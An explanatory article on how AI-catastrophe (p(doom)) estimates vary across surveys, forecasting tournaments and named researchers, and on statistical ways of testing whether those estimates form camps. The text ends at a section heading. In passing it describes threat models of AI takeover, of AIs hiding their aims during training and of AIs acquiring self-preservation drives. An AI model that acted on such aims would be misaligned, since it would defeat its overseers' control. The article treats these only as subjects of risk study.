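# Camps in AI Catastrophe Estimates and Agreement Within Them

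## What would it mean for catastrophe estimates to form camps?

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. People who study AI risk usually write it as p(doom). The term circulated among online rationalist writers from about 2009 and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several prominent computer scientists began to warn of the dangers. The number expresses a degree of belief. No AI has yet caused such a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Someone who answers 20% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked card from a set of five.

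The estimates span nearly the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, a ratio of about ten thousand to one. Other estimates fall between these, such as 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

Most of the numbers come from anonymous surveys, public statements or forecasting tournaments. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Anonymity lets respondents give numbers they might find embarrassing in public, but it does not ensure that busy or uninterested people reply. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, although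 seniority made little difference to the answers.

People who give estimates publicly under their own names choose the event, the deadline and how much to defer to others. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has put his independent impression above 50% and his estimate after taking others' views into account at 10–20%. If members of one group quote the first kind of number and members of another quote the second, a comparison of the groups partly reflects how much their members defer to others.

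Forecasting tournaments require much more work from participants than surveys do, so the resulting estimates reflect more thought. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict distant events, brought domain experts together with superforecasters, generalists with a very accurate record on short-term forecasting questions. Participants wrote out their reasons and argued in teams over several months. Nobody could score a forecast about 2100 at the time, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would answer. Participants had also been talking to one another, which matters a good deal for explaining any agreement among them.

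### Different events under one name

In the 2022 tournament, humanity counted as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and the main deadline was 2100. Grace and colleagues asked about a wider outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the general version of their question had no deadline. A world where billions of people live on but have permanently lost all say over their future would qualify. Researchers at several AI safety organisations were asked an even wider question: how likely is it that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended? Even a pleasant future in which nobody was killed could qualify if a far better one was available. One respondent complained of this ambiguity and said their estimate would be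 lower if the question covered only outright ruin.

Each of these events roughly includes the one before it, so a consistent person should give a larger number at each step. Someone could answer 3%, 10% and 30% to the three questions without changing their mind. The tournament allows a direct check because it asked the same people about two thresholds. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%.

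The size of the gap between groups can depend on which event they are asked about. In a follow-up project in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. After eight weeks, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried expert put it at 20%. The organisers also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major population decline and very low self-reported well-being. The median sceptic gave these a 30% chance and the median worried expert 40%. The two groups disagreed mostly about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

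Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress stays slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. An expert's unconditional estimate therefore also reflects their own view of how likely each scenario is.

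The word "catastrophic" doesn't help sort these estimates into camps. An expert study reported by the University of Queensland (2026) defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acts over the next five years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 20% estimate for AI that "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Neither quoted statement specifies extinction or a date.

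People's probability estimates do not always change logically when a question is reworded. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their question to random subsets of respondents. One version covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and 47% of those who received it answered 10% or more. Another covered only cases in which humans fail to control AI systems. Those cases are a subset of the first version's, so they cannot be more probable, yet 51% answered 10% or more. A four-point difference between separate random groups may well be chance, but the narrower version did not produce the lower share one would expect. Adding the words "within the next 100 years" to the general version lowered the share to 41%.

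The largest difference on nearly the same question comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). The organisers asked their audience the general version but added the condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded", and they offered ranges to tick, whereas the researchers had typed a number. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. Most of the difference probably reflects who goes to such an event, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. But nobody can say how much is due to the added condition, and the same uncertainty applies to any comparison of groups who answered different questions.

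### Four claims about camps

A camp is a set of people linked by an employer, a network or a school of thought, regardless of their estimates. Discussions of AI risk tend to mention three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. His estimate is above 95%. The safety teams of AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind try to make advanced systems controllable while their colleagues build them, and their members have a reputation for estimates in the tens of percent. The optimists, LeCun among them, expect AI to remain a manageable technology and put the risk below a few percent. If "optimist" just means someone with a low estimate, optimists agree by definition, so they count as a camp only if one can identify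 them by their arguments or affiliations before looking at their estimates.

The claim that estimates form camps can include up to four separate claims. The weakest is that the estimates form clusters, which are concentrations of estimates separated by ranges that contain few. A large set of answers to a single question would be evidence against clustering if the answers thinned out smoothly from low to high. Small heaps at 5%, 10% and 50% would not be evidence for it, because people favour round numbers. The distance between the sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 project would not be evidence for it either, because the organisers chose those people for disagreeing and left out people with views in between.

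Beliefs about AI can also be correlated without catastrophe estimates forming separate camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and described two world views, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The two views rest on correlations between answers. For example, experts who thought a misbehaving AI can always be switched off also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated. These correlations show which beliefs go together, but a population spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed would produce them too.

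The next claim is that the clusters match the known camps. Clusters might instead separate people who expect superhuman AI within five years from people who expect it in fifty, regardless of employer. If MIRI researchers and lab staff were scattered across every cluster, the claim would be false. Camps can also differ without forming clusters, when their typical estimates differ (between-camp spread) but their members' estimates overlap so much that the pooled answers show no gap.

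The third claim is that within-camp spread, meaning how far apart the members' estimates are, is small compared with either the spread of the whole field or the distance to the next camp. If two colleagues picked at random differed nearly as much as two people from different organisations, the claim would be false, even if the organisations' averages were far apart.

The last and most demanding claim is that members of a camp differ less than they once did because they influence one another. The first half of this claim is convergence, a fall in within-camp spread over time. A spread that was already small when first measured is not evidence of convergence, since people may have joined the camp because they agreed with it. Even if the spread did fall, mutual influence may not be the cause. Dissenters may have left, or everyone may have read the same alarming result. The best evidence against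 the claim would be repeated answers from the same people that show no narrowing despite plenty of discussion in between. A camp can also converge and still have a wide spread, so this claim could be true where the one about close agreement is false.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the general question from the researchers' survey. The researchers' own answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. The models' answers had a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. He thinks the models probably echo the same training data, including published expert polls. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. The spread narrowed because newer models had joined the pool, not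 because any model had revised its answer after seeing the others' answers, since Kauk queried them all on a single day in separate calls. Hiring could narrow the spread of estimates within a human organisation in the same way.

### How far apart are two estimates?

How closely a camp agrees depends on the scale used to compare its estimates. In percentage points, 0.01% and 1% are about one point apart, while 20% and 50% are 30 points apart. But a person at 1% thinks catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as a person at 0.01% does. Log-odds take account of this ratio. They are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p), which is the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not.

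| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

In log-odds, 0.01% and 1% are 4.6 units apart, the same as 50% and 99%, and slightly further apart than 20% and 95%. Optimists who all say "below a few percent" may therefore be the most united camp in percentage points but the most divided in log-odds. In the 2023 project, moving from existential catastrophe by 2100 to the broader harms halved the gap between the two groups in percentage points, from about 20 to 10, while the gap in log-odds shrank from 5.3 to 0.4.

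The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, by which a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor and so adds a fixed amount to their log-odds. Suppose two people see a test result that both consider four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The person at 20% moves from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. The person at 1% moves from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. Both have moved the same distance in log-odds, but the gap between them in percentage points has more than doubled. Distance in log-odds therefore measures how much evidence it would take to move one person to the other's estimate. Percentage points are better for judging the stakes of a decision, since expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% also have no finite log-odds, and surveys get many zeros, so an analyst has to drop them or replace them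 with an arbitrary small number.

Four summary figures recur in the evidence. Take five invented estimates: 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 95%.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 24.6%.
- The median is the middle answer once they are in order, here 5%.
- The interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers, here 2% to 20%.
- The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance), here 36 points.

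If the person at 95% changes to 40%, the standard deviation drops to 15 points and the mean to 13.6%, while the median and the interquartile range don't change. One outlier can therefore make a camp look divided, and one change of mind can make it look as if the whole camp had converged. Another advantage of the median and the interquartile range is that they mark the same people's estimates in log-odds, because the conversion keeps the estimates in the same order. The mean depends on the scale. Averaging the original five estimates in log-odds and converting back gives 12%, about half the ordinary mean.

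## Which camps have been described?

Measuring how closely a camp's members agree requires first defining who belongs to it. Several writers have tried to define the camps, and most sorted people mainly by why they worry and what they work on. Members of a camp defined this way may or may not give similar estimates.

### Ways of dividing the field

Richard Ngo, a researcher who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divided alignment researchers into five groups in *Five clusters of alignment researchers*. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Ngo calls the groups clusters, but they are camps because he identifies them by their reasoning and does not show a gap between their estimates.

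| Ngo's group | What its members stress | Kind of work | Central members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AIs with almost any goal would seek power, and might hide their aims during training | Very different from mainstream machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
| Structural risk | Interactions among many AIs, and competitive pressures that act outside training | Fairly close to mainstream machine learning, but more speculative | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
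| Constellation | AIs that seek power | More conceptual than mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
| Prosaic | Powerful AI will come soon, through larger models and more data | Experiments on real models, with little trust in theory | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | Misuse by people, more than AIs with the wrong goals | Closest to mainstream machine learning | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

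Only three of the five descriptions mention probability. The MIRI group thinks catastrophe very likely, the structural risk group thinks it more likely than not, and the Constellation group, named after a shared office, is more optimistic than either. Two people can therefore give similar numbers and still disagree about what would change their minds. Proof that AIs do not hide their aims during training should reassure Yudkowsky a good deal, but Critch less, because he worries about what happens when many AI-run companies compete. Ngo guesses that the five groups are roughly equal in size. He warns that any such division is "inherently very lossy" and asks readers not to make too much of the differences, given how much the groups agree on.

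His later list supports the warning. In 2026 he commented on a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. Another commenter had complained that the organisers mostly invited people who shared the outlook of Constellation and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ngo named five further groups: MIRI, the Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning, "multi-agent" or sociopolitical safety (where he placed himself), and Anthropic. He had earlier listed Hendrycks as a central member of the structural risk group, but now named him as the likely chief critic from academic machine learning. He also dropped the prosaic group and added a company, Anthropic, which he set apart by its friendlier attitude to racing ahead with AI, without claiming that its members share a coherent world view. If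 one observer can move a prominent researcher between camps, any measurement of agreement within camps will depend partly on whose list the analyst uses.

Aryeh Englander, who also writes about AI risk, uses three camps: doomers, worriers and dismissers. Only the doomers come close to being a band of probability, often giving estimates above 95% or even 99%. Englander traces these estimates to a belief that intelligence has a core ingredient, which an AI either has or lacks. On this view, an AI could become far more capable than people almost as soon as it acquired the ingredient. He later added a second common reason, the expectation that such AI will arrive before anyone learns to control it. His examples of doomers are Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who co-founded the research group EleutherAI.

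Worriers, by contrast, give estimates from below 0.1% to above 90%, which are too widely spread to form a cluster, however much worriers otherwise have in common. Englander guesses that they include most people who work on AI safety. They also disagree about policy, as some want to push ahead with AI research to develop the tools that alignment will need, and others consider this reckless.

Dismissers think policy should ignore the risk. Some expect powerful AI to be very far off, and some, such as Yann LeCun, expect AI to be easy to control. Others accept that the problem may be serious but dislike every proposed remedy, and a few would not much mind if AI replaced humanity. Someone in either of these last two groups could give a high estimate of the risk and still count as a dismisser.

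William Leiss and Richard Smith sort people by how much they trust human control over AI. Their chart, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, has four groups: people who think external control is sufficient, that the problem is solvable with effort, that external control is inadequate, or that alignment is unsolvable. It labels the last group "near-certain", although a person can be nearly certain of disaster on the present course and still believe that humanity could solve alignment with more time.

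### What members of each camp say now

Yudkowsky and Soares still fit the near-certain band. At their first meeting, Yudkowsky told the reporter who wrote the 2025 New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Soares, now MIRI's president, put the chance of human extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Neither gave a deadline. In log-odds, the two figures are as far apart as 50% and 91%, and Soares's is conditional.

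That condition matters to both men. The website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to giving a single p(doom). As *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* explains, one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The site says several probabilities would be better, each assuming a different response from society. It also denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, a figure it attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, and calls that much confidence "insane".

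Members of Ngo's structural risk group have given numbers nearly as high. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years. Critch gave 85% in a debate in November 2024. Both of these figures fit "more likely than not", but Hendrycks's earlier estimate does not.

Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2023 he published separate estimates for several events, all conditional on people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave about 20% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building such AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in the same period.

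In November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, which would lower the risk. The following week he told Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He gave perhaps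 a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

Christiano's rise from 20% in 2023 to about 50% is bigger than it looks, because the old figure assumed that someone had already built powerful AI, while the new one also accounts for the possibility that nobody does so within three years. Assuming full-speed development, as the new figure does, a central member of the group Ngo described as more optimistic has reached the edge of the structural risk band. Christiano has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so a classification by employer might now count him with the labs, although he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

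Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years is about 35%. His implied chance of extinction is lower, because he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks about a quarter of takeovers would lead to literal human extinction. Multiplying the two estimates gives roughly 9%. Greenblatt's estimate includes extinctions that take up to 300 years to happen.

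In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He is probably more worried about extinction than Shlegeris, whose higher figure of 35% is not for extinction alone.

The other estimates from Ngo's prosaic and mainstream groups are too loose to place precisely. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90% in 2023, when he was at OpenAI. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave 5–50% in October 2026. All three fit a reputation for estimates in the tens of percent, but Leike's range also includes the estimates of Hendrycks, Critch and Shlegeris.

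LeCun remains at the optimistic end. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison to another event of unknown probability replaces his earlier figure of less than 0.01%. Less prominent people have left the low band, including the blogger Liam Robins, whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, 2026). The two decimal places suggest a precision that nobody has, but the increase is large.

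A single person can also fall into different bands depending on what counts as doom. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his total is 44%. He considers himself more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety, which fits his 20% better than his 44%.

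Some people give no number, and they do not all hold the same view. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, warned in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, without giving a probability. The list of estimates in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives only "more than 0%" for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Shendruk also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about AI catastrophe more credible than anyone else's. Hinton partly agrees with them, since in August 2026 he repeated his estimate of 10–20% but told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess".

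These refusals could bias any comparison of camps based on public statements. If sceptics are more likely to think the question meaningless, a list of published numbers will contain too few low ones and make the field look more worried than it is. The list may also make the optimists look more united than they are, since it includes only those willing to say "practically zero".

### Two world views among 111 experts

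Public estimates come from people who chose to speak, each about a slightly different event. Field asked everyone in his 2025 survey the same questions, although these were about the beliefs behind catastrophe estimates, not the estimates themselves. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was doing the research. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers.

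Field drew nine statements from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Everyone | Standard deviation | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
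|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.98 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 3.34 | 1.17 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 1.18 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 1.07 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.13 | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
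| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.39 | 1.03 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ widely from everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn an AI off. They differ little on self-preservation drives and hardly at all on the value of safety work. However, their averages deserve little weight. Each is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that the averages come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers also came through the same fellowship.

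Field then measured how the answers were correlated. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people who agree more with one statement also tend to agree more with another. He drew a network of the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus how soon respondents wanted AGI, and connected two items if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. Three statements clustered together: future AIs will be tools, catastrophic risks are overstated, and we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and people who held it tended to want AGI sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" view combines the expectation that AIs will have self-preservation drives with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

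The threshold for drawing a connection was low. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared), so whether someone thinks AIs are tools may only weakly predict whether they think the risks are overstated.

Even perfect correlations between statements would not show that experts form two groups. Suppose experts differ only in how far they expect AI to act on goals of its own, and are spread evenly along a scale from 1 to 5. A person at 4 rates every "agent" statement 4 and every "tool" statement 2, while a person at 3 rates them all 3. Statements of the same kind would correlate perfectly with one another, and each tool statement would correlate at −1 with each agent statement. The network would contain two tight clusters of statements, even though the people were spread evenly along the scale. The clusters also depend on wording.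 If Field had asked whether catastrophic risks are *understated*, that item would have moved to the other cluster without any expert changing their mind.

Field's results therefore show a dimension along which experts differ on several questions at once. To find separate groups, an analyst would have to place each person along it and look for a gap. The published figures allow only a rough check. If half the respondents chose 1 and half chose 5, the standard deviation would be 2, and if they spread evenly over the five answers, it would be 1.41. Field's values run from 1.03 to 1.32, so no statement split the sample into two extreme halves. The figures cannot rule out two milder groups, one at 2 and the other at 4, which would give a standard deviation of 1.

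Survey responses suggest considerable overlap between the two views. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with a defining statement from each world view. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

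Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the prediction that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs as they become more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could just as well be reversed, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

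The survey also included an experiment that tested more directly whether arguments change minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts and had them rate the nine statements again after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, was the baseline. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes the lack of a clear change as support for robust, coherent world views, but the support is weak because only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, and spending a few minutes on a short excerpt is a weak test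 of convictions.

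## How can camps be told apart from one wide spread?

The range of catastrophe estimates, from under 0.01% to 99.9%, depends only on the lowest and highest answers. The standard deviation uses every answer, but it can't separate camps from an even spread either. Suppose ten people answer 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. In another group of ten, one person answers 5%, four answer 27%, four answer 73% and one answers 95%. Both groups have a range of 90 points and a standard deviation of about 29 points, but nobody in the second group answers between 27% and 73%.

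Social scientists face the same problem when they ask whether voters have split into hostile blocs. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, reviewed 322 articles from eight political science journals and found at least twenty ways of measuring polarization. About 57% used a distance, such as the gap between two parties' averages, and 14% used variance. Only 3% measured whether the answers had more than one peak.

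Camps are hard to identify partly because "polarization" has several meanings. *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes nine and gives a formula for each. Five of them are relevant here.

| Sense | What it measures | Needs groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Distance from the lowest answer to the highest | No |
| Dispersion | Typical distance from the overall mean | No |
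| Distinctness | How little the groups overlap, or how few people stand between them | Yes |
| Group divergence | Distance between the groups' means | Yes |
| Group consensus | How close members are to their own group's mean | Yes |

"Spread" in this list means the range. Any claim that estimates form camps concerns the last three rows, each of which can change while the others stay the same. Two camps can move further apart while the members within each disagree as much as before. The camps can also keep the same averages while outlying members move closer to their camp's average, which raises consensus but not divergence.

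An analyst can group people by information other than their estimates, such as employer or political party, or by the estimates themselves, treating each peak in the distribution as a group and each valley as a border. Groups based on the estimates can never overlap, because each person's group depends on which side of a border their estimate falls. An analyst can only discover that someone at MIRI and someone at an AI lab gave the same estimate by also knowing where they work.

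### Likeness within groups, distance between them

The economists Ray and Esteban (1994), in *On the Measurement of Polarization*, call a society polarized if it consists of clusters whose members are very similar to one another and very dissimilar to the members of other clusters. In their model, a person's antagonism towards someone else has two ingredients: identification with the people who share the first person's position, and alienation from the other person, which grows with distance. Multiplying the two and adding up over every pair of people gives the index

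P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ × πᵢ^α × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

where πᵢ is the number of people at position yᵢ, and α sets how much having company strengthens antagonism. At α = 0 company makes no difference, and the index reduces to the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

The value of α can determine whether the index rises or falls when people within a camp come to agree. In a small example, four people put the risk at 5%, two at 75% and two at 95%. The four with higher estimates then all settle on 85%. At α = 0 the index falls from 2,720 to 2,560, because a disagreement of 20 points has disappeared. At α = 1 it rises from 8,000 to 10,240, because those four now form a single group. Ray and Esteban require polarization to rise when two small groups that lie close together merge in this way. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, prove that, in models of this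 type, the index meets the requirement exactly when α is greater than zero.

The index is poorly suited to catastrophe estimates. It treats people as alike only if they hold exactly the same position, so someone at 94% and someone at 95% belong to different groups. It also doesn't account for who works with whom. The result depends on the scale used for positions, too. Ray and Esteban applied their index to the logarithm of income, so that doubling a small income counts as much as doubling a large one. Using log-odds for probabilities is a similar choice.

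### The share of variance that lies between camps

Mehlhaff's cluster-polarization coefficient (CPC) keeps the idea of likeness within and distance between, but it lets the analyst say who belongs to which group. Write x for one person's estimate, m for the mean of that person's camp and M for the mean of everybody. Then

x − M = (x − m) + (m − M)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − m)² + (m − M)² + 2(x − m)(m − M). Now add this up over all the people. The last term vanishes, because m − M is the same for everyone in a camp and the distances x − m within a camp sum to zero. That leaves

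total sum of squares = within-camp sum of squares + between-camp sum of squares

CPC = between ÷ total = 1 − within ÷ total

The CPC is 0 if all the camps have the same mean, and 1 if the camps have different means and the members of each camp agree exactly. In the between-camp sum, each camp's squared distance from the overall mean must be multiplied by the camp's number of members. Mehlhaff's printed formula omits this weighting, but computing the CPC as 1 − (within-camp sum ÷ total sum) avoids the problem.

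Here are nine invented people in three camps, with the sums worked out in percentage points and in log-odds.

| | Estimates | Sum of squares (points) | Share of within-camp total | Sum of squares (log-odds) | Share of within-camp total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High camp | 90, 95, 99% | 40.7 | 17% | 3.01 | 21% |
| Middle camp | 10, 20, 30% | 200.0 | 83% | 0.92 | 6% |
| Low camp | 0.01, 0.1, 1% | 0.6 | 0.2% | 10.65 | 73% |
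| Within camps | | 241.3 | | 14.58 | |
| Between camps | | 14,852.3 | | 154.77 | |
| CPC | | 0.98 | | 0.91 | |

As a check on one entry, the low camp's three estimates in log-odds are −9.21, −6.91 and −4.60, with a mean of −6.90. Their squared distances from that mean are about 5.32, 0.00 and 5.33, which add up to 10.65.

The CPC depends on which people belong to which camp, while a measure of variance ignores this. Suppose the same nine estimates belonged to camps of 90, 20 and 0.01%, of 95, 10 and 1%, and of 99, 30 and 0.1%. A chart of the estimates would look the same, and their range and standard deviation would not change, but the CPC, calculated in percentage points, would drop from 0.98 to 0.007. Variance can even fall as agreement within camps grows. If all nine people in the original camps adopted their own camp's mean, the total sum of squares would fall slightly, from 15,094 to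 14,852, while the CPC would rise to 1.

With few answers, chance alone produces a respectable CPC. If someone assigned n people to k camps at random, the camps' means would still differ a little, and Mehlhaff shows that the expected CPC is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For nine people in three camps that is 0.25. Under his sampling distribution, which assumes a bell-shaped spread of answers, one random division in twenty would give a CPC above 0.63. With 45 people in three camps, the average falls to about 0.05 and the one-in-twenty mark to about 0.13. His correction removes the upward bias:

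adjusted CPC = 1 − (1 − CPC) × (n − 1)/(n − k)

The adjusted coefficient averages zero for random camps and can be negative. In the example, the adjustment leaves the figure for percentage points at about 0.98 and lowers the log-odds figure from 0.91 to 0.89. Both are still far higher than chance would explain.

However, a high CPC does not show that there are gaps between the camps. The highest estimate in the low camp is 1% and the lowest in the middle camp is 10%, a difference of nine percentage points, while neighbouring estimates within the middle camp are ten points apart. In log-odds, the step from 1% to 10% is 2.4 units, about the same as the 2.3-unit steps within the low camp. So no clear gap separates the low camp from the middle one on either scale.

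Much of the strong overall CPC comes from the high camp. The CPC for the other two camps alone is 0.74 when estimates are in percentage points and 0.79 when they are in log-odds. An analyst with three camps therefore needs to compare them in pairs as well as all together.

### How the scale changes the tightest camp

In the example, the low camp accounts for under 1% of the within-camp variance in percentage points, but 73% when the same estimates are converted to log-odds. It looks like the tightest camp on the first scale and the loosest on the second. The middle camp's share falls from 83% to 6%. Someone could therefore use percentage points to show that sceptics agree closely, or log-odds to show that they don't. Neither choice would be dishonest, since percentage points suit questions about decisions and log-odds suit questions about evidence.

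Log-odds are very sensitive to how people write very small numbers. Suppose the most sceptical person in the example answers one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. The CPC calculated from log-odds drops from 0.91 to 0.81, because the low camp now looks badly divided, while the CPC calculated from percentage points barely changes. Yet few people can tell those two degrees of belief apart in themselves, and some would write either number to mean "no". Reports of agreement among sceptics should therefore give results on both scales and check how much the most extreme answers affect the log-odds result.

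### Camps cut from the estimates themselves

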